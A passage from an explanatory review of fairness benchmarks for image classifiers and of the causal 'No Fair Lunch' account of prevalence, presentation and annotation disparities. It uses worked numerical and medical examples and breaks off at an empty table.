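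Ranks also ignore the size of a difference. On one large chest X-ray collection, with patients divided by sex, all eleven methods had an overall AUC between 86.3 and 88.8, yet they received ranks from 1 to 11. On small datasets the differences were much larger, and the same method could help on one and hurt on another. Resampling raised the AUC for the worse-off sex from 78.5 to 88.5 on brain scans but lowered it from 78.0 to 64.6 on photographs of the retina. The test sets held only about 110 scans and 84 photographs, so chance could account for much of this reversal. The 18 comparisons are also not independent, since many use the same images with patients grouped by a different attribute.

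The selection rule did have a significant effect. For ordinary training, choosing the model by its worst-group performance gave an average rank of 1.49 among the three rules on worst-group AUC, while choosing by overall performance gave 2.53. The difference of 1.04 is above the critical difference of 0.78. On overall AUC, choosing by the worst group ranked 0.73 lower, just under the critical difference. A hospital could therefore improve results for its worst-off group without any mitigation method, by choosing its final model on worst-group performance.

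Zong and colleagues concluded that model selection deserves more attention, and the evidence supports that. It is less clear that selection matters more than the choice of method. The better selection rule raised worst-group AUC by about 1.1 points on average, less than SWAD did. Only the rule's gain was statistically significant, partly because the difference needed for significance is much smaller when comparing three options than when comparing eleven.

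MEDFAIR also trained models on one collection of chest X-rays or brain scans and tested them on another of the same type. Again, no method significantly outperformed ordinary training, and some that had ranked above it on the original collection ranked below it on the new one.

### Seven datasets with separate tuning

Tan and colleagues tuned the methods much more extensively, searching 100 to 200 combinations of settings for each method on each dataset. These settings included the learning rate and the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes. The whole benchmark took over 10,000 GPU hours. The results below are averages over five runs.

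NH-Fair chose the ordinarily trained model by its distance to the optimum, then compared each other method's models with it on validation images. It preferred models that improved accuracy for both groups and chose the one with the smallest gap between them. If there were none, it accepted a model that narrowed the gap by helping the worse-off group and hurting the other. If there were none of those either, it accepted a model that was worse for both groups but close to the ordinarily trained one. This order is meant to prevent levelling down.

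The table gives overall performance, followed by the gap between the two groups. Both are measured in AUC (multiplied by 100) for the skin datasets, HAM10000 and Fitzpatrick17k, and in accuracy for the others.

| Dataset (task; groups) | Ordinary training | RandAugment | LAFTR | Last-layer retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (wavy hair; sex) | 86.57 / 6.76 | 86.72 / 6.80 | 86.55 / 6.93 | 86.58 / 6.74 |
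| UTKFace (sex; white or non-white) | 92.75 / 2.26 | 93.19 / 2.34 | 93.17 / 2.61 | 92.73 / 2.63 |
| FairFace (seven racial categories; sex) | 66.76 / 0.87 | 68.37 / 1.44 | 66.44 / 1.76 | 63.20 / 1.59 |
| Facet (visible face; sex) | 67.55 / 4.31 | 67.83 / 3.78 | 70.74 / 2.82 | 66.87 / 4.92 |
| HAM10000 (malignant lesion; age) | 88.35 / 4.11 | 89.09 / 4.99 | 86.71 / 6.18 | 87.06 / 5.30 |
| Fitzpatrick17k (malignant lesion; skin tone) | 89.74 / 2.92 | 91.29 / 2.51 | 90.95 / 2.87 | 89.99 / 2.93 |
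| Waterbirds (type of bird; background) | 85.63 / 2.87 | 86.09 / 3.14 | 85.72 / 3.56 | 89.83 / 1.47 |

LAFTR narrowed the gap on Facet from 4.31 to 2.82 but widened it on HAM10000 from 4.11 to 6.18. Last-layer retraining raised accuracy on Waterbirds by more than four points but lowered the AUC on HAM10000 by more than one.

Of these four changes, only the gain from last-layer retraining on Waterbirds is well outside the usual variation between runs, with a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. By comparison, the gap on HAM10000 varied by 2.1 points between runs of ordinary training and by 3.0 between runs of LAFTR. LAFTR's accuracy on Facet is even less reliable, with a standard deviation of 7.49 points. Four runs near 67%, the level of ordinary training, and one near 84% would produce that average and standard deviation.

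Other reversals are much larger than the variation between runs. Separate heads, which clearly performed best on CIFAR-10S, reduced accuracy on Waterbirds from 85.6% to 74.6% and widened the gap from 2.9 points to 20.4. MCDP, which penalises differences between the two groups' distributions of scores, lowered accuracy on CelebA by more than six points but raised the AUC on Fitzpatrick17k by almost two.

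Success on validation images was a poor guide to success on test images. Last-layer retraining improved results for both groups on the validation images of all seven datasets, but on the test images of only two. The twelve methods other than RandAugment improved on ordinary training for both groups in just 22 of 83 tests.

### Data augmentation

Tan and colleagues recommend one exception, RandAugment, which randomly distorts training images. They left out its colour changes because some of their tasks involve skin tone. They say it consistently improves parity between groups without reducing performance.

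Their results support only part of that description. Overall performance rose on all seven datasets, by 0.15 to 1.61 points. Results for the worse-off group improved on six and stayed the same on HAM10000. But the better-off group usually gained more, so the gap between groups widened on five datasets and narrowed only on Facet and Fitzpatrick17k. Demographic parity improved on five datasets and equalised odds on four. RandAugment is therefore a good choice for getting the best result for every group, but a doubtful way to make results equal.

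It also shows how little a rank test can detect with seven datasets. Among the thirteen methods that could run on every dataset, RandAugment had an average rank of 3.0 for overall performance, and ordinary training had 6.1. RandAugment beat ordinary training on all seven datasets, but the difference was not statistically significant because the gap of 3.1 ranks is below the critical difference of about 6.9. If the two methods were equally good, the chance that one of them would win all seven times is 1.6%. However, RandAugment was singled out as the best of a dozen alternatives, and such a streak is far less surprising with that many candidates.

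Changing the optimiser sometimes helped as much as RandAugment did. In their main comparison, Tan and colleagues tried only two optimisers, SGD and Adam. When they later trained ordinary models on Fitzpatrick17k with AdamW, the AUC rose from 89.7 to 91.4, slightly above RandAugment's 91.3. On Waterbirds, Adagrad raised the accuracy of ordinary training to 87.8%, compared with 86.1% for RandAugment. Ordinary training could therefore achieve some of RandAugment's gains with a different optimiser, though RandAugment might also have improved with these optimisers and so may still be useful.

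Tan and colleagues also combined RandAugment with three mitigation methods on two datasets. With group DRO on UTKFace, RandAugment raised accuracy from 92.5% to 92.9% and reduced the gap from 2.4 points to 1.6. On HAM10000, the same combination reduced the gap but lowered the AUC from 87.7 to 87.1.

### Large pretrained models

Tan and colleagues tested whether models trained on far more images have smaller gaps. They used large vision-language models, which take an image and a question and answer in words. Without first training the models on the dataset, they asked questions such as whether the person in a photograph had wavy hair. The table again gives accuracy followed by the gap.

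| Dataset | Ordinary training | LLaVA-1.6 34B | Qwen2.5-VL 72B | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 86.57 / 6.76 | 44.83 / 20.75 | 68.76 / 4.70 | 74.04 / 4.47 | 83.71 / 7.62 |
| UTKFace | 92.75 / 2.26 | 97.12 / 1.81 | 96.78 / 2.36 | 97.25 / 0.85 | 97.02 / 1.70 |
| FairFace | 66.76 / 0.87 | 66.91 / 1.84 | 65.57 / 1.79 | 59.40 / 5.71 | 56.52 / 6.35 |
| Facet | 67.55 / 4.31 | 58.14 / 0.72 | 68.41 / 6.04 | 57.75 / 1.42 | 67.54 / 3.83 |
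| Waterbirds | 85.63 / 2.87 | 86.95 / 11.39 | 92.41 / 2.28 | 90.77 / 3.59 | 88.62 / 5.76 |

All four models were more accurate than the specially trained network on UTKFace and Waterbirds but less accurate on CelebA. Gemma had the smallest gap on UTKFace and nearly the largest on FairFace. LLaVA had the smallest gap on Facet but was about nine points less accurate than a network with ordinary training. Larger models were usually more accurate than smaller ones in the same family, but not fairer. From the smallest LLaVA to the largest, average accuracy rose from 68.2% to 70.8% and the average gap nearly doubled, from 3.9 points to 7.3.

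The wording of the question could matter more than the choice of model. With the original question about wavy hair, a smaller Gemma model had a gap of 1.8 points on CelebA. When the researchers asked it to classify the hair as wavy or non-wavy, accuracy rose from 66.2% to 74.8%, but the gap grew to 23.6 points. Whether hair counts as wavy is partly a matter of judgement, so some errors may come from the model and the annotators using different thresholds. The test images may also have been in the models' training data. All of these models came out in 2025 or earlier, so the figures may not apply to current ones.

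Mitigation was no more consistent for CLIP, an older model that matches images with captions. Two methods for debiasing it reduced its gap on CelebA from 16.0 points, one to 15.6 and the other to 13.7. On Fitzpatrick17k, both widened the gap from 2.3 points, and the method that had done better on CelebA doubled it.

Jin, Xu and colleagues (2024) had already examined pretrained models in medicine with *FairMedFM*, a benchmark of 20 models and 17 datasets, about half of them for classification and the rest for outlining organs or lesions. They tested mitigation for classification on chest X-rays, skin lesions and eye images, with patients divided by sex. They adapted each model either by training only a new last layer or by using LoRA, which also adds a small number of trainable parameters inside the network.

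| Adaptation and mitigation | Average AUC | AUC, women | AUC, men | AUC gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Last layer only** | 76.07 | 75.51 | 76.04 | 0.53 |
| With group DRO | 75.70 | 75.15 | 75.68 | 0.54 |
| With resampling | 75.66 | 76.01 | 75.45 | 0.56 |
| With LAFTR | 75.80 | 76.15 | 75.69 | 0.46 |
| **LoRA** | 82.52 | 83.25 | 81.30 | 1.95 |
| With group DRO | 79.54 | 79.95 | 78.73 | 1.22 |
| With resampling | 83.27 | 84.32 | 82.46 | 1.86 |
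| With LAFTR | 80.50 | 80.08 | 80.70 | 0.62 |

Mitigation made almost no difference when only the last layer was trainable. Under LoRA fine-tuning, both LAFTR and group DRO reduced the AUC gap between the sexes by lowering AUC for both, while resampling raised AUC for both and left the gap almost unchanged. Switching from last-layer training to LoRA changed AUC more than any mitigation method did. These figures are averages over the three datasets, so they would not show whether a method helped on one and hurt on another.

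### Weak baselines, tuning and selection

These benchmarks suggest that the inconsistent results may come from how methods are tuned and selected, regardless of the kind of bias in the data. Researchers who propose a method have a strong incentive to tune it carefully, and less incentive to tune the ordinary training they compare it with. They may also choose, from several reasonable selection rules, the one that most favors their method. The method then wins on its first benchmark but loses its advantage when someone else tunes all the methods equally.

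Zong and colleagues reviewed 17 earlier papers and found that five, including *Learning Not to Learn*, did not state how they chose their final models. Another of the 17 reported the best test result separately for each measure, which nobody could do in practice without knowing the test labels.

Selection alone can reverse a verdict, as group DRO's results on HAM10000 demonstrate:

| Selection rule | Method | AUC | AUC, worse-off group | AUC gap |
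|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best overall AUC | Ordinary training | 88.27 | 83.61 | 5.30 |
| Best overall AUC | Group DRO | 88.96 | 85.23 | 4.33 |
| NH-Fair's own rules | Ordinary training | 88.35 | 84.67 | 4.11 |
| NH-Fair's own rules | Group DRO | 87.66 | 83.98 | 4.98 |

Group DRO is better on all three measures under the first rule and worse on all three under the second, and a paper could honestly report either result. The differences are smaller than the usual variation between runs on this dataset, so a change of rule can easily reverse them.

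Weak baselines matter too, even in a benchmark that tunes its baseline carefully. In overall performance, ten of the thirteen methods beat ordinary training on Waterbirds and nine on Fitzpatrick17k, but only two on CelebA. A different optimiser also helped ordinary training most on Waterbirds and Fitzpatrick17k, by 2.1 and 1.7 points, compared with less than one point on each of the other five datasets. With AdamW, ordinary training would have beaten eight of the nine methods that beat it on Fitzpatrick17k.

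Network size had a similar effect. Tan and colleagues ran the main comparison with ResNet-18, a fairly small network. The larger ResNet-50, trained on Waterbirds in the ordinary way, reached 90.3% accuracy, slightly more than last-layer retraining achieved with ResNet-18.

Unequal tuning can also work against new methods. MEDFAIR gave every method 20 tuning runs, but ordinary training had only one setting to tune, the learning rate, while ODR had five. Twenty runs are enough to search one setting thoroughly, but they cover very few of the possible combinations of five. Some methods may therefore be better than their MEDFAIR ranks suggest.

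This explanation accounts well for differences of one or two points, but less well for larger ones. On Waterbirds, Tan and colleagues define the two groups by background alone, so an average can hide errors on birds against an unusual background. Their equalised-odds score, where 100 is perfect, is more sensitive to such errors. Last-layer retraining raised that score from 66.5 to 97.8, while the best ordinary network of any size reached 80.6. Tuning the baseline closed the difference in accuracy but left most of the difference in equalised odds.

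A weak baseline also cannot explain why the mitigation methods rank differently across datasets. Last-layer retraining had the second-highest accuracy of all the methods on Waterbirds and the lowest on FairFace. A better-tuned ordinary model would make both results look worse by comparison, but it would not change how the mitigation methods rank against one another. Poor tuning of last-layer retraining only on FairFace could change that ranking, though the researchers searched for its settings separately on each dataset.

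MEDFAIR suggests that a method works when it targets the bias in the data and fails when the data contain a different bias, or several at once. Waterbirds fits this explanation. Its training images have a strong spurious correlation that its test images lack, and last-layer retraining was designed for that situation. NH-Fair splits the other six datasets at random, so their test images contain the same biases as their training images. But Waterbirds also had one of the weakest baselines, which may have left more room for improvement. NH-Fair offers a third explanation, that a link between birds and backgrounds is easier to remove than differences between groups of people. Because Waterbirds is the only dataset that differs in these ways, the results can't distinguish between the three explanations.

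Neither benchmark can test whether matching the method to the bias would make the results consistent, because neither has datasets whose biases are known and separate. NH-Fair does not analyse where the bias in each dataset comes from, because most datasets combine several sources and it is hard to attribute a gap to any one of them. MEDFAIR does list likely sources, but it gives two or three for eight of its ten datasets. For the other two, both collections of brain scans, it lists only spurious correlation.

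## Three ways a training set can be biased

To test whether a method has to match the bias, researchers need a clear way to tell biases apart. *No Fair Lunch* (Jones et al., *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2024) proposed one for medical images that classifies biases by cause: a condition may be more common in one group, it may look different in that group, or annotators may label it differently there. The approach comes from research on models that fail when they move between hospitals. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2020) used causal diagrams to describe how a training set can differ from the patients a model is later used on. *No Fair Lunch* applied the same diagrams to differences between groups within one dataset.

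### How to read a causal diagram

A causal diagram shows variables connected by arrows from causes to effects. An arrow from one variable to another means that setting the first to a different value, while holding everything else constant, would change the probabilities of the second variable's values. A missing arrow is also an assumption, namely that the first variable has no direct effect on the second.

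Castro and colleagues use skin cancer as an example. Sunlight damages skin cells, and the damage can cause cancer. Sunlight also raises vitamin D levels, and some people's genes make skin damage more likely. The diagram contains three basic patterns:

- **Chain** (sunlight → skin damage → cancer): Sunlight and cancer are correlated. Among people with the same amount of skin damage, however, knowing their exposure to sunlight does not help to predict cancer.
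- **Common cause** (vitamin D ← sunlight → skin damage): People with more vitamin D tend to have more skin damage, although vitamin supplements would not cause any. The correlation disappears among people with the same exposure to sunlight.
- **Common effect** (sunlight → skin damage ← genes): Sunlight and genes are unrelated in the whole population but correlated among people with damaged skin. If someone has damaged skin but rarely goes out in the sun, their genes are a more likely explanation.

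In a larger diagram, two variables are independent if no open path connects them. A path can follow arrows in either direction, and it is open, meaning it can carry a correlation, unless it contains a common effect. Holding a middle link or a common cause fixed closes the path, while holding a common effect fixed opens it. Statisticians call this rule d-separation.

The rule about common effects matters because a dataset contains only the people who were selected for it. If both a person's group and their health affect whether they get a scan, then group and health will be correlated among people with scans, even if they are unrelated in the population. Diagrams show this with a selection variable S, which has the same value for everyone in the dataset.

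### An unbiased dataset and three ways to break it

Jones and colleagues' diagrams have five variables besides S:

- **Z** is the patient's actual condition, which nobody observes directly.
- **Y** is the label in the dataset, such as a recorded diagnosis.
- **A** is the sensitive attribute.
- **X_Z** stands for the image features that the condition causes, such as a skin lesion.
- **X_A** stands for the image features that reveal the attribute, such as skin pigmentation when the attribute is race.

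In the simplest unbiased dataset, the condition causes both the lesion and the label (X_Z ← Z → Y), the attribute causes pigmentation (A → X_A), and nothing connects the two halves. The formal definition is that the label is independent of X_A given X_Z:

P(Y | X_Z, X_A) = P(Y | X_Z)

Pigmentation does not help a classifier predict the label once it has the information in the lesion, so ordinary training does not favor classifiers that use it. A classifier trained on such data can still do worse for one group, for instance because it was poorly trained, but Jones and colleagues count that as a fault of the algorithm rather than a bias in the dataset.

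An arrow from A to any of the other three variables breaks the condition. Below, a and a′ are two groups.

- **Prevalence disparity** (A → Z): The condition is more common in one group, so P(Z | a) ≠ P(Z | a′). This opens the path X_A ← A → Z → Y.
- **Presentation disparity** (A → X_Z): The same condition looks different in different groups, so P(X_Z | Z, a) ≠ P(X_Z | Z, a′). The path is X_A ← A → X_Z ← Z → Y.
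- **Annotation disparity** (A → Y): People with the same condition get different labels, so P(Y | Z, a) ≠ P(Y | Z, a′). The path is X_A ← A → Y.

The path for presentation disparities contains a common effect, X_Z, which normally closes it. Predicting the label from the lesion opens the path, because it amounts to holding X_Z fixed. For example, if a disease leaves fainter marks in one group, a faint mark is stronger evidence of disease in that group, so knowing the patient's group helps the classifier predict the label.

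Selection can create the same connections without a direct arrow from A. An arrow from race or sex to a disease also need not mean that the attribute itself causes the disease. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar classification but does not treat the attribute as a direct cause. In its diagrams, groups differ because an unobserved factor is distributed differently among them. This factor could be exposure to social conditions that affect health.

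### The three disparities in numbers

An invented example with 1,000 people from each of two groups, A and B, shows what a classifier would learn in each case. In group A, 20% have a disease. A visible sign appears in 80% of the sick (its sensitivity) and is absent in 90% of the healthy (its specificity). So 160 sick people and 80 healthy people in group A have the sign, and the chance that one of them has a positive label is 160/240, or 66.7%.

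In each case, group B differs from group A in only one respect. In the prevalence case, only 10% of group B have the disease. In the presentation case, only 40% of the sick people in group B show the sign. In the annotation case, half of the sick people in group B are wrongly labeled healthy.

| Group | Positive labels | People with the sign | Chance of a positive label with the sign | Chance without the sign |
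|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 24% | 66.7% | 5.3% |
| B, prevalence case | 10% | 17% | 47.1% | 2.4% |
| B, presentation case | 20% | 16% | 50.0% | 14.3% |
| B, annotation case | 10% | 24% | 33.3% | 2.6% |

If the image reveals the group, a classifier that fits the training data perfectly will learn these percentages. If it classifies a person as sick when the chance of a positive label is above 50%, it will find 80% of the sick people in group A and none of those in group B, whichever disparity is present.

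In both the prevalence and annotation cases, 10% of group B's examples are labeled positive, so a researcher who checks only the share of positive labels in each group cannot tell the cases apart. Rebalancing also treats them alike. To bring group B to 20% positives, it counts each positive example twice and each negative example 8/9 times.

In the prevalence case, rebalancing fully corrects the bias. The 80 sick people with the sign count as 160 and the 90 healthy people with it count as 80, which restores the chance to 66.7%. In the annotation case, the chance rises only to 52.9%, because half of the 160 people in group B who have the sign and a negative label are in fact sick, and rebalancing keeps their wrong labels. In the presentation case, group B already has 20% positives, so rebalancing changes nothing.

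The partial repair in the annotation case could easily be mistaken for a complete one. Because 52.9% is above the 50% threshold, the classifier would now classify everyone with the sign as sick in both groups, as it should. With a threshold of 60%, it would still miss every sick person in group B. A remedy may therefore appear to work in an experiment that measures only accuracy at one threshold, even though it has not removed the bias.

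A classifier that uses only the sign has an AUC of 0.85 in group A. In the prevalence case, its AUC in group B is also 0.85, because AUC does not depend on how common the disease is. In the presentation case, the AUC in group B drops to 0.65, and no training method can raise it if the image contains no other evidence of the disease. In the annotation case, the true AUC in group B is 0.85, but a researcher who tests against the wrong labels will measure 0.81.

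A gap between groups therefore does not by itself show that a classifier is badly trained. Jones and colleagues make this point about presentation disparities, where the disease may be harder to see in one group. Pfohl and colleagues prove more generally that, of the kinds of difference they study, only a pure difference in prevalence guarantees equal true-positive and false-positive rates, and only if the classifier does not use group membership.

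### A remedy for each disparity

Jones and colleagues think ordinary training is usually appropriate when a disparity reflects a real difference that will persist when the classifier is used. When the disparity is unwanted, they recommend the following.

- **Prevalence:** Collect more data, rebalance by subgroup, augment the images or use fair representation learning.
- **Presentation:** Collect better data. It is unclear whether any training method can correct the problem in general.
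- **Annotation:** Relabel the data by one consistent standard. A training method can correct the labels only by making strong assumptions about how they went wrong.

Castro and colleagues had reached similar conclusions about differences between training and test data. If only prevalence differs, they recommend weighting each example by its label's frequency in the test population divided by that label's frequency in the training data. In the example above, this gives the weights of 2 and 8/9. They saw no comparable solution for the other two problems without strong assumptions.

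Fair representation learning fits prevalence disparities less well than the list suggests. In the prevalence case, the sign appears in 24% of group A and 17% of group B, so it helps the adversary guess the group, and plain adversarial debiasing will tend to suppress it. The class-conditional version would not suppress the sign, because within each class it is equally common in both groups (80% of positives and 10% of negatives).

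In the annotation case, by contrast, the sign is equally common in both groups, so plain adversarial debiasing would not penalise it. But among people with negative labels, 10% of group A and 17.8% of group B have the sign, so the class-conditional version would penalise it. In the presentation case, both versions would. In their own 2025 experiments, Jones and colleagues also found little benefit from removing group information when prevalence differed between groups.

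### The "no fair lunch" argument

Jones and colleagues go further and argue that no method can work against every kind of bias. They call this "no fair lunch", after the "no free lunch" theorems, which they cite for the claim that no model can perform perfectly in every setting. The argument runs as follows:

1. A fair classifier is one that performs well on data from which the unwanted disparities have been removed.
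2. What such data would look like depends on which causal arrows connect the attribute to the condition, the image and the label, and on which of those arrows are unwanted.
3. Different causal diagrams can produce exactly the same training data.
4. Those diagrams can require different classifiers.
5. Therefore no method is right for every dataset, and the training data alone cannot show which method is right for a given one. Every method relies on causal assumptions, whether or not its developers state them.

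They apply the same reasoning to measures of fairness. A measure that suits one diagram can be misleading under another.

The third step may seem doubtful, because the table above does distinguish the three cases. In the prevalence case 17% of group B have the sign, and in the annotation case 24% do. But this helps only someone who already knows that the groups differ in a single respect. Here are the 1,000 people of group B in the annotation case:

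| Label | With the sign | Without the sign |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 80 | 20 |
| Negative | 160 | 740 |

In this example, 200 of these people are sick and half of them have the wrong label. The counts would be the same if every label were correct, only 100 people were sick, and the sign appeared in 17.8% of healthy people instead of 10%, perhaps because a harmless condition also produces it. A person with the sign has a 66.7% chance of being sick if the labels are wrong, but a 33.3% chance if they are right. The data need relabelling in the first case, while ordinary training already gives the correct answer in the second.

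No analysis of these records can show which of the two explanations is correct, so researchers need a different kind of evidence to identify the bias. A hospital could get this evidence by re-examining the 160 people who have the sign and a negative label, since half of them would be sick under one explanation and none under the other.

Selection causes a similar ambiguity. Group B's 10% prevalence could be real, or 20% of both groups could be sick, with sick people in group B only 4/9 as likely as everyone else to reach the clinic. If the classifier is meant for the whole population, rebalancing would be right only in the second case. Pfohl and colleagues show that when selection depends on both the label and the group, even a perfect classifier for the observed data may not carry over to the population. Standard fairness tests may also be invalid unless researchers make assumptions about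 how selection works.

*Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) independently supports this conclusion with a mathematical proof. It shows that no method that enforces one fixed independence condition between features, attribute and label can keep a classifier's error stable under every kind of change in how attribute and label are related. Both kinds of adversarial debiasing enforce such a condition. In experiments on three simple artificial datasets with different causal structures, neither of the two conditions tested gave the best accuracy on all three.

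Algorithms that try to infer the diagram from data do not remove the difficulty. Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Humility*, applied three of them to Adult, the dataset of personal records. One algorithm could find a pathway that another found absent or left unresolved. Zanna and colleagues also separate two problems that "no fair lunch" combines: factual uncertainty about which arrows exist, which better data may reduce, and disagreement about which arrows are acceptable, which is partly moral. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (2022), which Jones and colleagues cite as closely related to their argument, also sets out what a measure of fairness must do to be useful in causal analysis.

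The argument is sound, but it shows only that no method can succeed on every conceivable dataset. It does not establish how often real datasets differ in the relevant way, or that such differences explain the inconsistent results better than weak baselines do. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, accept that a standard set of methods might be possible in fields where datasets share one causal structure. They think medical imaging is too varied for that, because scanners, patients and diagnostic procedures differ.

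### Mixed biases

Jones and colleagues acknowledge that each of their diagrams contains only one disparity, while a real dataset may contain several. Even a simple benchmark can have more than one. The coloured digits have only a prevalence disparity, since most reddish training images are zeros and colouring a digit doesn't change its shape. CIFAR-10S has a prevalence disparity too, but if Jones and colleagues are right that removing colour changes how the objects look, it also has a presentation disparity.

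A remedy that works on one kind of bias can fail when that bias is combined with another. If group B in the example had both the lower prevalence and the weaker sign, the chance of a positive label with the sign would be 30.8%. Rebalancing would raise it to 50%, but raising it further would require better images.

For example, models that outline tumours on breast MRI scans do worse on younger patients. Researchers commonly attribute this age gap to younger patients' denser breast tissue, which would be a presentation disparity. *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation* (2025) considered another possible cause, worse machine-generated labels for younger patients. Its experiments showed that models learn and amplify the bias in such labels. But they ruled out both greater sensitivity to label quality and a simple imbalance in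 the number of difficult cases as the source of the age gap. The paper concludes that the images differ in kind between age groups, so balancing the number of cases is not enough.

*CIPHER* (Jia, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tries to address several biases at once. Its diagram has four pathways from the attribute to the image: a direct one, one through the disease, one through how the dataset was sampled, and one through both the disease and the sampling. The method uses an image generator to add synthetic training images in four ways. Two create new images, specifying either the disease alone or the disease and the group. The other two edit real images, changing either the patient's apparent group or the disease.

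Using all four kinds of image reduced gaps more reliably than using any one kind. Jia and colleagues trained classifiers on one chest X-ray collection and tested them on another. Compared with training with the disease-only images, the combination reduced the largest AUC gap between age groups by 35.8% and between racial groups by 43.7%, while average AUC rose by only 0.001.

This suggests that combining remedies can help when the bias is mixed, but it is weak evidence for the causal account. Each kind of synthetic image affects more than one pathway, so we cannot tell from the experiment whether a particular remedy corrected a particular bias. The diagram also has no separate variable for the label, so it leaves out annotation disparities. Jia and colleagues describe the pathway through the disease as a difference in how the same disease looks in different groups. But in a causal diagram,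 holding the disease constant would close that pathway, so it cannot represent such a difference.

### Features that do not separate

The definition of an unbiased dataset divides an image into features of the condition and features of the attribute, but some features may belong to both. For example, the contrast between a lesion and the skin around it depends on both the lesion and the person's skin tone. Such a feature is a common effect of the attribute and the condition, so a classifier that uses it will find a correlation between the two even if they are unrelated in the population. Jones and colleagues include a diagram of these shared features in their 2025 paper.

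The same paper acknowledges that fair representation learning is not guaranteed to recover X_Z. Features that reveal nothing about the attribute can depend only on X_Z, but they may preserve only part of it. For example, a network that produced the same features for every image would satisfy the independence condition but be useless for diagnosis. Proving that training will recover all of X_Z requires strong assumptions about how the images arise.

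### Labels that come from the image

The diagrams also assume that the disease causes the image and, separately, the label. Castro and colleagues suggest checking this by asking whether digitally editing the image before it was labelled would have changed the label. A biopsy result would stay the same, so it fits the diagrams, but a dermatologist's judgement that a lesion looks suspicious would change, because the image causes that label.

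The right remedy can depend on the causal direction between image and label. Suppose a radiologist labels images by eye, using the same standard for both groups, and gives a positive label to 66.7% of images with the sign and 5.3% of those without it. If the sign appears in only 7.7% of group B, then 10% of group B will have positive labels, as in the prevalence case. But this dataset is unbiased, because the label depends only on the sign. Rebalancing group B to 20% positives would raise the share of its images with the sign that are labeled positive from the correct 66.7% to 81.8%.

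Jones and colleagues' definition of an unbiased dataset and their proof about same-distribution tests still apply when the image causes the label, but the remedies they match to each disparity may not. The causal direction can be hard to determine for chest X-rays, because large public collections take their labels from radiology reports. A report may record only what the radiologist saw in the image, or it may also draw on blood tests and other results. Castro and colleagues therefore think that the direction is sometimes unclear, and that researchers should state which one they assume.

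## Medical examples where the same data call for opposite remedies

Jones and colleagues illustrate the "no fair lunch" argument with six medical examples, one pair for each kind of disparity. The two datasets in a pair can show the same statistical pattern, yet a classifier should use the group difference in one and ignore it in the other. Jones and colleagues call a causal pathway fair if a classifier should use the information it carries, and unfair if training should ignore or correct that information.

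| Disparity | Pattern in both datasets | Fair pathway | Unfair pathway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | One group has more positive labels | Alzheimer's disease is more common in older people | Racial groups have unequal access to a dermatology clinic |
| Presentation | The same disease looks different in each group | Breast density differs between men and women | Some places refer patients for ultrasound later than others |
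| Annotation | Similar images get different labels in each group | Doctors take age into account when diagnosing osteoporosis | Labelling software reads reports in one language better than in another |

### Prevalence: Alzheimer's disease and skin lesions

In a collection of brain scans, positive labels for Alzheimer's disease are more common among older patients because age raises the risk. In a collection of skin lesion pictures used to predict biopsy results, positive results are more common in one racial group because the groups have unequal access to the clinic that supplied the pictures. Without the variable names, the two sets of records could be identical.

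Hiding age from the Alzheimer's classifier would harm both older and younger patients. Suppose that 20% of a clinic's older patients and 2% of its younger ones have the disease, and that a sign on the scan appears in 80% of the sick and 10% of the healthy. An older patient with the sign then has a 66.7% chance of being sick, and a younger one 14.0%. If the clinic sees equal numbers of both, a classifier that cannot use age will estimate a 49.7% chance for everyone with the sign. Older patients may go without care because this estimate is too low for them, and younger ones may have needless tests because it is far too high. Where a scan does not reveal age clearly, Jones and colleagues suggest telling the classifier the patient's age, since doctors also use such risk factors.

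For the skin lesions, leaving the difference between the groups in place would be a mistake. In the earlier selection example, 20% of each group was sick, but sick people in group B were less likely to reach the clinic. A classifier trained in the ordinary way on the clinic's records would estimate a 47.1% chance of disease for a person in group B with the visible sign, when the correct figure for such a person in the whole population is 66.7%. If access became equal, doctors who relied on this classifier could put off biopsies that people in group B need. Conversely, if people with poor access come only when a lesion looks serious, the share of positive results among them will be too high, and the classifier will recommend too many biopsies.

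### Presentation: breast density and late referral

Breast cancer can look different in men and women because their breast tissue differs in density, so a classifier needs to interpret their images differently. Adversarial debiasing against sex would push the classifier towards using the same criteria for both sexes. Since far fewer men get breast cancer, those criteria would mostly fit women, and the classifier could miss cancers in men.

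In the ultrasound example, referral policies differ, so patients in some places are scanned at a later stage of disease. Ordinary training can lead the classifier to associate the marks left by a particular scanner with the advanced disease common where that scanner is used. If a late-referring district starts referring patients earlier, the classifier may miss early disease in the patients the new policy was meant to help.

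It is less clear what to do instead. Hiding the location might let the classifier apply what it learned about early disease in the other district to the late-referring one, but only if early disease looks the same on both districts' scanners. Adversarial training could also damage disease features that are tied to the scanner, much as it damaged object features on CIFAR-10S. Collecting early scans from the late-referring district would be safer.

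### Annotation: osteoporosis and the language of reports

The prevalence of osteoporosis and of the diseases that resemble it varies with age. Doctors therefore consider age when choosing between diagnoses, and may give different labels to similar CT scans from patients of different ages. A classifier trained in the ordinary way will reproduce this practice by using age-related features. Relabelling every scan by a rule that ignores age would discard evidence that usually makes the diagnosis more accurate.

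In the other example, which is hypothetical, software extracts labels for chest X-rays from radiology reports. It makes more mistakes on Spanish reports because its training data were mostly in English. A classifier trained on these labels can learn that the same shadow is less likely to mean disease when the image comes from a scanner in a Spanish-speaking area. Patients there would go undiagnosed, and a test that used labels from the same software would not reveal the problem.

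The osteoporosis example is the least convincing of the fair ones. Using age is reasonable overall because it improves diagnosis on average, but it can lead to systematic under-diagnosis of young patients who have the disease. An annotation disparity is defined as a difference in how people with the same condition are labelled, so the definition covers these patients.

### Would the difference persist?

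Jones and colleagues offer what they call "a simplistic guide" to telling fair pathways from unfair ones. A pathway is probably unfair if it would no longer exist in an imagined unbiased setting where people will use the classifier. This makes fairness a question of how training data differ from future data.

The difficulty is the word "unbiased". If it describes an ideal hospital, then we must already know which differences are unjust before we can imagine one, and the test adds nothing. If it describes the real hospital that will use the classifier, the test is a forecast, and a forecast can come apart from justice in two ways:

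| | The difference is not unjust | The difference is unjust |
|---|---|---|
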